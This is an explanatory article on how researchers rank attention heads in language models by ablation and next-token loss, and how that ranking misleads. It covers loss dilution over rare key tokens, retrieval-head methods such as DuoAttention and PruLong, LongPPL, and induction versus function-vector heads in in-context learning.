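# Finding which attention heads matter from next-token loss alone, and how it misleads

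## Background: attention heads, next-token loss and what it means for a head to matter

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers want to know which heads a given ability depends on, for instance to understand how a model does arithmetic, or to shrink the model without losing that ability. A common approach is to switch heads off, or turn them down, and see how the model's next-token loss changes. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The approach needs neither labelled answers nor a theory of what any head computes, but its results are easy to misread.

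In 2019, papers led by Paul Michel and Elena Voita showed that a transformer can lose a large share of its heads and still perform nearly as well. Most early work on removing heads used small models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described heads as separate parts whose outputs add up, which is now the usual description. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) used next-token loss to fit a gate value between 0 and 1 for every head in models of up to eight billion parameters.

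### How a transformer predicts a token

A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token of the text. That vector (the token's embedding) is the starting value of a running sum, the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own. The model then works through a stack of layers. In every layer the attention heads add their outputs to the sum, and then an MLP block, a small feed-forward network, adds its own. By the end the vector at a given position is simply

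final vector = token embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs.

The model multiplies this vector by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because multiplication distributes over a sum, we can split each logit into contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The split is exact only if we hold fixed the rescaling step just before the unembedding.

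An attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at all positions up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of those vectors, passes it through two matrices, and adds the result to the current position:

head output at position i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_V · W_O

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. W_V determines what the head extracts, and W_O determines where in the stream the result goes. So the tokens a head reads from are determined separately from the information it moves, as Elhage and colleagues stress. Each head also reads from and writes to a small subspace of the stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap.

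An MLP block works on one position at a time, so it cannot fetch anything from earlier tokens, but it can transform what the heads have brought. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a small invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron in the next MLP block responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Real models are much messier. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

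### Next-token loss and perplexity

The loss on a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The next-token loss of a text is the average over all its tokens. No one has to label the data because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text already contains the correct answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

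Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives these probabilities to the five words after "The":

| Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| France | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| is | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average loss is 1.69 and the perplexity is 5.4. Suppose removing one head cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.20. The average loss rises to 1.97 and the perplexity to 7.1. If removing a different head instead cuts the probability of "of" from 0.90 to 0.225, the loss and perplexity rise to the same values, because each removal divides one token's probability by four. By this measure the two heads are equally important, although one helped with a fact about France and the other with a preposition.

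When a researcher computes the loss on a text, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, not from its own guesses. The loss on a worked solution to a maths problem therefore measures how well the model continues a correct solution, which is presumably easier than producing one. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, but this matters little here because a model splits text the same way with or without a given head.

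### Four meanings of "this head matters"

Ablation, the basic tool of this work, means replacing a component's output with something else, such as zeros or the component's average output, and running the model again to see what changes. Researchers mean at least four different things when they say a head matters, and what ablation reveals depends on which they mean.

One is the head's direct contribution, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. Computing it takes only a single run of the intact model. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, the head's direct contribution is zero because its whole influence passes through the neuron, yet the completion fails without the head.

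The total effect of removing a head is the change in the output once every later component has responded to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared total effects with direct contributions for whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter model, using prompts that test factual recall. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct contribution because later components partly made up for the missing layer. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later components. In early layers, total effects were large and direct effects were almost absent, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

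A head is necessary for a capability if the capability fails without it. This is a stronger claim than saying that removing the head raises the loss, since removal may make a model slightly worse at many things without disabling any of them. Removing a large set of components also weakens a model in general, whatever those components do. Li and Subramani correct for this by also removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and they count only the drop in accuracy beyond what the random removal causes as evidence of necessity.

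Finally, a head may belong to a sufficient set, one that reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Almost any large set will do this to some degree, so *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a candidate set matches the full model more closely than random sets do. "Sufficient" has a different meaning in activation patching, which copies a component's output from one prompt's run into another's. There, a component is sufficient if inserting its output from a clean run restores performance in a corrupted one (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). The neuron alone is sufficient for "Prize" in this sense, because the copied output already reflects the head's effect on the neuron.

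Heimersheim and Nanda describe two toy circuits in which the meanings come apart. In each circuit only component C connects to the output, and C reads from A and B. In one circuit C needs both of its inputs, and in the other it needs only one of them. For component A the four meanings give:

| Question about A | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the output | none | none |
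| Total effect of removing A | large | none |
| Necessary? | yes | no |
| In a sufficient set? | yes: A, B and C | yes: A and C, though B and C would also do |

Most problems arise when either of two inputs, A or B, is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one component at a time would discard both, and the behaviour would then fail. Real models contain this kind of redundancy, including backup heads that take over when other heads are removed.

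The same circuit shows why finding a sufficient set does not prove that it is the only one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make this point about interpretability methods in general, and add that a low loss does not identify a single solution when several fit equally well. They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half were worded loosely enough to be read as stronger causal claims than the evidence supported.

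### Two practices that share the name "task-agnostic"

In model compression, a "task-agnostic" method tries to preserve all of a model's abilities, because the engineer does not know what people will use the smaller model for. Engineers measure this using general text. *AIMER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes C4, a large filtered collection of web pages, as the widely adopted choice of text for deciding what to cut, though it studies experts, which are interchangeable MLP blocks, rather than heads. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) uses only the model's weights to choose which attention heads to remove, but judges the result by perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. On OPT-6.7B, perplexity was 18.5 with an eighth of the heads removed, 27.9 with a quarter removed and 152 with half removed. These figures measure how well the pruned model predicts encyclopaedia prose,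 not whether it can still add numbers.

In interpretability research, the term instead means that the researcher picks a dataset to represent a task and measures next-token loss on it without contrast prompts, labels or a hypothesis about mechanism. Nam and colleagues do this with maths solutions, syntax problems and commonsense questions. Choosing maths solutions plainly ties the measurement to maths, so the method is agnostic only about how the model does the maths.

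Some work draws on both traditions. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads by masking them one at a time on 128 to 256 examples from each of three reasoning datasets. It also reports the pruned model's perplexity on WikiText-2 to check performance outside those datasets.

### Why researchers want such methods

The main alternative is activation patching with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", one can copy in activations from "The Louvre is in" and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Everything else about the prompt stays the same, including the language, the grammar and the fact that it concerns a location. Plain ablation lacks this control, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it disturbs the output if the component was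 relevant to any of these things.

That control takes work, and Ferrando and colleagues list the effort of designing templates and counterfactual data among the main shortcomings of patching. For some tasks, a template is hard even to imagine. Nam and colleagues give the example of two problems from the same maths benchmark, one about an infinite sum of cosines and the other about the complex roots of a quadratic equation. No single template covers both. Models also tend to solve such problems in several written steps, and a method that measures only one answer token reveals little about those steps. Next-token loss can be applied to a long free-form answer as easily as to a single word, because it scores every token.

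Causal head gating also takes little compute. It adds one adjustable number per head, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and takes minutes to fit even for a model with billions of parameters. Patching components individually requires a separate run of the model for each one.

### Two ways to be wrong

A ranking of heads by next-token loss can miss a head that a capability needs. The risk is greatest when the loss is measured on general text, where the capability may hardly appear. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing pruning methods mainly preserve fluency and neglect performance on particular tasks. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that models pruned using C4 as a guide kept 60.7% of their general capability but 0.4% of their coding ability. C4's filters remove code, which makes this result less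 surprising.

Perplexity also worked badly as a target in *GPTailor* (2025), a method that cuts and recombines whole layers. When the search for a smaller model aimed for low perplexity on WikiText instead of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the score on a summarising task fell from 12.99 to 0.06. These results concern pruning more broadly, so they show that the danger is real but not how large it is for attention heads.

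The ranking can also select a head that the capability does not need. Solving a maths problem on paper involves reading English and writing formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, and heads that help with either can lower the loss on maths solutions. Nam and colleagues describe their own method as favouring sensitivity over precision, meaning it is better at catching relevant heads than at excluding irrelevant ones.

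Contrast prompts reduce this problem but do not remove it. Li and Subramani used them to find the heads and MLP blocks behind each of six tasks, then ablated each task's set. With one of their two scoring methods, ablating a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' sets did. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. The components that the sets shared were mostly MLP blocks, but the few shared heads they examined in one Llama model also had general-purpose roles.

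Which error is worse depends on what the ranking is for. If an engineer deletes the low-ranked heads, the model loses a capability when the ranking has missed a head that matters, whereas a wrongly selected head only leaves the model slightly larger. Selecting heads that aren't specific to the ability being studied is the worse error for someone trying to explain how the model does arithmetic, or to switch off one ability and leave the rest alone.

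## Choosing the text and the tokens over which the loss is averaged

Before removing any head, a researcher has to decide what text to measure the loss on and which of its tokens to count. Researchers usually count all tokens equally. This uses all the data and requires no judgement about which tokens are important, but the average can hide that the model no longer has a capability used to predict only a few tokens.

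### How an average hides a few tokens

Take a passage of 1,000 tokens on which a model has a mean loss of 2.5 nats (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). Suppose that the model can predict two of the tokens, say a surname and an account number, only by retrieving them from much earlier in the text. Removing the heads that do the retrieving raises the loss on each of those two tokens by 6 nats, so their probabilities fall by a factor of about 400. A token that had a probability of 0.9 now has one of 0.002. The capability is gone, but the average hardly moves:

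rise in mean loss = (2 × 6) / 1,000 = 0.012 nats

Perplexity goes from 12.18 to 12.33, a rise of about 1.2%.

Suppose another head makes every token slightly easier to predict, perhaps by tracking the style of the text, and removing it raises the loss on each token by 0.02 nats. Each token then loses about 2% of its probability, which a reader of the model's output would probably never notice. But the mean loss also rises by 0.02 nats, so this head ranks above all the retrieval heads combined.

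More generally, if a fraction f of the tokens depends on a head and removing it raises the loss on each of them by δ nats, the mean loss rises by f × δ. With δ at 6 nats, removing the retrieval heads would raise the mean loss more than removing the other head if more than one token in 300 depended on them. Whether the mean loss shows their importance therefore depends heavily on the text.

### Heads that retrieve

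In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found heads of this kind with a "needle in a haystack" test. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. As the model wrote each token of its answer, they checked which earlier token each head attended to most. If that token was in the hidden sentence and matched the one the model was writing, they counted it as copied by that head. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies, averaged over about 600 tests with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

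About 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head, and roughly half to three-quarters scored zero. When Wu and colleagues masked the top 20 retrieval heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, the model scored 63.6 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads.

The damaged model still wrote fluently. Asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco, it suggested going to the beach, although the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. Loss averaged over all tokens is bad at detecting this sort of failure, because a model that writes fluently presumably still predicts most tokens well.

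### DuoAttention: counting only the tokens that need retrieval

In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) wanted to find these heads to save memory. A transformer stores a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, for its heads to read. On a long text, this cache can outgrow the machine's memory. A head that reads only nearby tokens doesn't need most of it.

Their method gives each head a gate α. The gate mixes two versions of the head instead of simply scaling its output:

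head output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × streaming attention

Full attention reads all earlier tokens. Streaming attention reads only the most recent tokens and the very first tokens of the text, which many heads attend to regardless of their content. During fitting, it read the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. Heads that share stored keys and values, as in many newer models, also share a gate. All gates start at 1, and the model's weights stay fixed.

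The gates are fitted on a long passage from a book with ten random passkeys of 32 words each hidden in it. At the end, the model has to repeat all ten, and only the tokens of those repeated passkeys are used to compare the gated model with the intact one. The loss is the squared distance between the two models' last hidden vectors on those tokens, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates, rather than next-token loss. The second term pushes a gate towards 0 unless full attention in that head affects the hidden vectors at the repeated passkeys. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the highest gates keep full attention and the rest switch to streaming.

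This also worked well on tasks other than passkey retrieval. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, a Llama 3 8B model with half its heads streaming averaged 40.2, compared with 40.1 for the intact model. A Llama 2 7B model with three-quarters of its heads streaming averaged 34.5, compared with 37.5 for the intact model.

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary text would not have been enough to find these heads, because local context predicts most tokens and few tokens carry any signal about long-range retrieval. They tested this on Mistral 7B by fitting one set of gates on passkeys and another with the language-modelling loss on all tokens of natural text. They then hid an eight-word passkey at 100 depths in a text of 30,000 words and counted exact matches, and also measured performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They plot the accuracies without stating the values,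 and describe the results with the passkey gates as significantly better. Choosing heads by their attention patterns on the same passkey data also did worse than fitting gates.

The dilution argument predicts this result, but the comparison has two weaknesses. It changes both the text and the set of scored tokens, so we can't tell which made the difference. The main test, passkey retrieval, is also almost the same task that one of the two sets of gates was fitted on.

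### Ordinary text can work too

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cache Me If You Can* (2025). Their method, PruLong, also selects which heads can switch to streaming attention, but it minimises plain next-token loss over natural long texts such as books and code repositories. It also treats each gate as an on/off switch and targets a chosen share of streaming heads.

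They tested each of the two methods with each text, using Llama 3.1 8B with 70% of its heads streaming. Each column below covers a different kind of task, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method and text used to choose heads | Recall | Answering from retrieved documents | Learning from many examples | Extracting data from HTML | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95.2 | 59.5 | 83.9 | 32.9 | 55.0 |
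| DuoAttention, passkeys | 49.2 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 18.3 | 22.0 |
| DuoAttention, natural long text | 38.6 | 51.9 | 77.4 | 17.0 | 43.0 |
| PruLong, passkeys | 65.2 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 16.9 | 23.0 |
| PruLong, natural long text | 91.4 | 61.1 | 81.6 | 30.2 | 38.0 |
| PruLong, long-context instruction data | 21.6 | 46.2 | 71.2 | 3.4 | 17.0 |

Recall is the task closest to passkeys, yet next-token loss on natural text preserved it far better than either method did with passkeys. DuoAttention got worse at recall when it used natural text, even with four times as many fitting steps, so Xiao and colleagues seem to have been right about their own objective. One possible reason is that matching the intact model's hidden vectors on every token penalises all changes, including those that don't affect the prediction.

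Dilution didn't ruin PruLong, probably in part because its text came from books and code repositories, which contain many long-range dependencies. The intervention also matters. A head switched to streaming attention can still read recent tokens, so a head that helps a little everywhere by reading nearby text loses almost nothing. The 0.02-nat head of the worked example would therefore not look important under this intervention, but it would if a researcher removed heads completely. PruLong's success doesn't show that averaging over all tokens is safe for complete removal, and Bhaskar and colleagues tested only one model in this comparison.

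The three PruLong rows use the same loss on three different texts, and recall ranges from 21.6 to 91.4. The choice of text can matter as much as the choice of tokens.

### What later methods measure

Much of the later work on finding long-context heads still scores only the answer. *BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) searches for sets of heads that can switch to a sliding window of 1,024 tokens. It scores each set by the share of needle prompts on which the model gets every answer token right, so easy tokens elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute the score.

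Needle prompts can also overstate how much long-context ability is left. With half the heads of Qwen3 8B switched, the model kept 90.3 of its original 99.1 points on needle tests, but only 41.8 of 57.1 on LongBench. The needle prompts were still a useful guide, since the best fixed ranking of heads scored only 34.7 on LongBench.

Other researchers have tried to find heads that matter for more than retrieval. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that retrieval heads matter most on recall tasks, but that other heads are also among the most important on other tasks, so a list fixed in advance can miss them. *SGD-KV* (2026) uses a summarising task to find heads that retrieval tests miss. According to *ChampionKV* (2026), an earlier method, HeadKV, scores heads on examples that combine retrieval with reasoning.

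Even within retrieval, a score based on copying misses heads that work from the meaning of a passage rather than its exact words. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) instead measures how far each head's output pushes the model towards the answer token. Ablating the heads it selected destroyed performance on a test with few literal matches, and required fewer heads than when they were selected by attention. Arithmetic and recall of stored facts stayed at their normal level, which suggests these heads were fairly specific to retrieval.

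Artificial prompts may be an adequate substitute for real text. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* found that the retrieval heads models learn from synthetic data overlap heavily with those they learn from real data.

### Finding key tokens in ordinary text

Passkeys and needles come with known answer tokens, whereas a natural document has no labels for the tokens that need distant information. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, find them by having a reference model predict each token twice, once from the whole preceding text and once from only the last few thousand tokens. The difference is

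long-short difference = log P(token | full context) − log P(token | short context)

A token counts as a key token if this difference is above 2 and its log-probability under the full context is above −2. This means the distant text must multiply the token's probability by more than 7.4 and bring it above about 0.135. A token that goes from 0.05 to 0.6 qualifies, but one that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 does not, because the model still predicts it poorly. LongPPL is perplexity computed over only the key tokens.

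Fang and colleagues checked the method on LongEval, a benchmark in which a model must recall a number from a named line of a long list. Most of the reply repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the distant text. The long-short difference alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and adding the second condition raised this to 98.2%.

Key tokens are rare in natural documents. In a set of long government reports, Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of tokens met even the first condition. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) selected 3,920 key tokens from 49 such reports, about 80 per report, and found none in a 50th report. If removing the retrieval heads cost 6 nats on just 1% of tokens, the mean loss would rise by 0.06 nats, which would rank them above the 0.02-nat head. On short web pages, which have no distant text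 to retrieve from, removing the same heads might have no measurable effect on the loss.

Dividing tokens into a few that need distant text and many that don't is a simplification. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) measured how loss changes when the available context doubles in length. In almost all settings, loss fell on more than 40% of tokens, and it fell on more tokens than it rose on. Many of these changes may be tiny, but a high threshold for key tokens discards all the tiny ones, including any that reflect real use of the earlier text.

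### How well does perplexity track ability?

Researchers have questioned perplexity as a measure of long-context ability since at least 2023. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity was less sensitive than retrieval tasks to a model's failure to use its context, and that it ranked models differently from those tasks. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* concluded that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information.

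Fang and colleagues reply that the problem is which tokens the loss is averaged over, not perplexity itself. They computed three versions of perplexity for a range of models on 50 government reports and correlated each version with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure has a correlation near −1.

| Tokens counted | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
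|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All, with more weight on those that gain from distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Changing the thresholds usually made little difference, although with the weakest setting tested, the correlation with RULER was only −0.69. A small reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, worked about as well as one with 72 billion parameters.

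*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds some support from training. As a model continued to train on long texts, its loss on key tokens fell along a predictable curve while its RULER scores improved. This is weaker evidence than a correlation across different models, because many things improve together during a single training run.

None of this tests whether loss on key tokens ranks heads correctly. Fang and colleagues compared whole models, which differ from each other in far more ways than a model differs from a copy with one head removed. It seems plausible that their result extends to heads, but this needs a direct test, such as ablating the top-ranked heads and checking whether the model can still retrieve.

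Ordinary perplexity does better in some settings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts is a good guide to performance on short tasks, and that the link weakens only as texts get longer. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures for judging different styles of written reasoning. For Gemma 3 4B, ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. The reasoning was short, so there was little distant text for LongPPL to detect. Key tokens chosen for one capability are therefore not better in general.

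A more basic objection comes from Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They first prove a version of the dilution problem, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones:

1. Suppose that a transformer can copy a string correctly and confidently, however long the string gets.
2. Flip one bit of the string. In a long enough input, one changed symbol barely alters the model's output probabilities.
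3. The model therefore still writes out the original string, which is now the wrong answer.
4. Its loss is high only at the flipped bit. Dividing by the length of the string makes that error vanish from the average.

If the model copies the original with complete certainty, its mean loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer. The proof assumes a common type of position encoding, a model that always picks the most probable token, and a floor on how small a probability can get. It shows that such failures must exist but doesn't show that they are frequent. Tests on Gemma 3 4B, using a row of 0s ending in a single 1, showed the same trend with some noise.

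Veličković and colleagues accept that LongPPL may avoid this problem, because it averages over far fewer tokens. Their second argument applies even to a single token, because loss depends on confidence as well as on being right. For a model that answers yes/no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c, the mean loss is

−a × log(c) − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.999 has a higher loss of 0.69, and so a higher perplexity, because its rare mistakes add so much to the loss.

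They also trained a small transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On strings of training length, saved versions of the model with lower loss tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. The correlation was positive on strings of 128 bits, eight times as long as any in training, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses.

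Ablating a head may make a model less confident without changing any of its answers, and the loss would rise as if the model had lost some ability. If the model was already overconfident, ablating the head could even lower the loss. Choosing better tokens doesn't fix this, so it helps to record accuracy on the scored tokens alongside the loss.

### Which tokens to score and how to weight them

Instead of discarding most of the text, a researcher can give some tokens more weight. Fang and colleagues did this in training by weighting each token by how much the full context multiplies its probability, up to a maximum of 5. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on books with these weights, its accuracy on LongEval after 200 steps was 46%, compared with 24% with the usual equal weights. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) also found, in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, that unequal weights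 improve long-context ability, and that a much smaller model can supply the short-context predictions needed to compute the weights.

Soft weights were a much worse measure of ability than a strict cut-off, though, probably because they leave most of the weight on the other tokens. If the key tokens are 1% of all tokens and have a weight of 5, while the rest have a weight of 1, the key tokens carry only about 5% of the total weight.

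Applied to the passage of 1,000 tokens, the options give these results, in nats:

| Tokens counted | Rise from removing the retrieval heads | Rise from removing the head that helps everywhere | What the choice can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 0.012 | 0.020 | Abilities that few tokens need |
| All, with a weight of 5 on the two retrieval tokens | 0.060 | 0.020 | Abilities that even fewer tokens need |
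| Only the two retrieval tokens | 6.0 | 0.020 | Everything the model does on other tokens |

Averaging the loss over only the key tokens changes the order of the ranking, but it doesn't remove heads that are useful for predicting text in general. Those heads help predict the key tokens too, so their scores never drop to zero.

Averaging the loss over few tokens also makes the estimate noisy. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that documents with fewer than ten key tokens often gave unstable LongPPL values, so it skipped those documents. Choosing richer text may be a better remedy. *Beyond Length* applies the same contrast between long and short context to whole training documents, and keeps those in which the distant text helps prediction most.

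The set of key tokens has to stay the same for every head. If a researcher reselected it after each removal using the damaged model, removing the retrieval heads would also remove the benefit of distant text. The tokens that show the damage would then no longer qualify as key tokens, and removing those heads would look harmless.

The long-short contrast finds only tokens that depend on distant text. For arithmetic or grammar, the relevant information may be only a few words away, so a researcher needs another way to pick out the tokens, such as marking the digits of an answer. This brings back some of the labelling that next-token loss was meant to avoid. The researcher also has to guess where the capability shows up, and scoring only the final digits of a worked solution would miss heads that matter for the earlier steps.

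## Choosing the measure: two scores for in-context learning that pick different heads

After choosing the text and the tokens, a researcher has to choose a score to measure the capability. For in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt without any change to the model's weights, different scores can pick out different heads. A score based on next-token loss led researchers to credit induction heads, which copy repeated text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared that score with accuracy on actual tasks in 12 models and found that accuracy depends mainly on other heads.

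### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

In-context learning usually means few-shot learning. The prompt gives some examples of a task followed by a new case, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", and the model has to continue with "Cairo". Few-shot accuracy is the share of such prompts that the model answers correctly.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) instead measured how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

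token-loss difference = mean loss on the 50th token − mean loss on the 500th token

Both losses are averages over many texts. If the loss is 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4 nats, so the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, which only changes the sign. They preferred this score because it is more general than few-shot learning and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but they noted as a drawback that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour.

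The subtraction cancels any effect that is equal at both positions. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the score stays at 0.4, however useful the head was. The score also leaves out whatever the model learned from the first 50 tokens. Ten short word pairs may take up only about 50 tokens, so a model could infer the task in a typical few-shot prompt by the 50th token, where the score starts measuring.

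Early evidence suggested that the score might not track few-shot ability. Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same score, a loss difference of about 0.4 nats, in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, although larger models are much better at few-shot tasks. The larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues listed the constant score as unexplained, but suggested that the same fall in loss is probably harder to achieve when the loss starts lower.

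### Induction heads and function-vector heads

An induction head completes a repeated pattern. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, then at the next "Mrs" the head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit. This depends on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in 2021.

To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt give the model 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language is no help in predicting the second copy. The score adds up the attention that each repeated token pays to the token that came next the first time:

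induction score = Σ_i (attention from r′_i to r_{i+1})

Averaging this over 1,000 random sequences and dividing by the total attention gives a score between 0 and 1. The score measures where a head attends, but not how it uses the information there.

A function-vector head carries information about which task the examples demonstrate. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) summed the average outputs of a few such heads to get one vector per task. When they added the vector for "give the opposite" to the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it completed sentences like "The word 'x', means" with the right antonym 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it.

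Yin and Steinhardt score these heads using the method of Todd and colleagues:

1. Run the model on many prompts for a task t and average the head's output. Call the average ā_t.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples in a prompt, so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Call the shuffled prompt p̃.
3. Run the model on p̃ with the head's output set to ā_t, and see how much the probability of the correct answer y rises.

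function-vector score = P(y | p̃, head output set to ā_t) − P(y | p̃)

If the probability of "Cairo" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The method is activation patching, but with an average output instead of the output from a single run. A head's final score is its mean over many tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

The function-vector score measures a change in the probability of a few-shot answer, while the induction score is computed from attention to random tokens. We should therefore expect function-vector heads to do better than induction heads in a test of few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. Comparing induction heads with random heads is more informative.

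### Removing each kind of head

The 12 models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families and had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt removed 1% to 20% of the heads in each model, or roughly 10 to 200 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. They used mean ablation, replacing each removed head's output with its average over the task data.

They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Eleven of these tasks came from a set of 37 by Todd and colleagues, and eight were new. They used the other 26 tasks from that set to score heads, which kept the test separate from the selection. For the token-loss difference, they used 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models.

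The two kinds of head were mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing many heads in order of induction score will therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

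Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion to deal with this. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and took the next one on the list. They likewise skipped the top 2% by induction score when removing function-vector heads.

Without exclusion, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy most, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random ones. With exclusion, the two measures gave opposite rankings in the larger models:

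| Heads removed, with exclusion | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Above 1 billion parameters, about the same as removing random heads | Above 345 million parameters, larger than for function-vector heads, by a margin that shrinks with size |
| Function-vector heads | Large, and further ahead of induction heads in larger models | Above 345 million parameters, smaller than for induction heads |

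In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind changed the token-loss difference about as much as removing random heads.

### How much the measure explains

Yin and Steinhardt say earlier work reached a different conclusion because it used a different measure, didn't separate correlated heads, and in some cases studied only small models. They consider the measure the most important reason, and their experiment supports this. Both columns of the table use the same models and the same procedure for choosing heads, so only the measure can explain why the ranking reverses.

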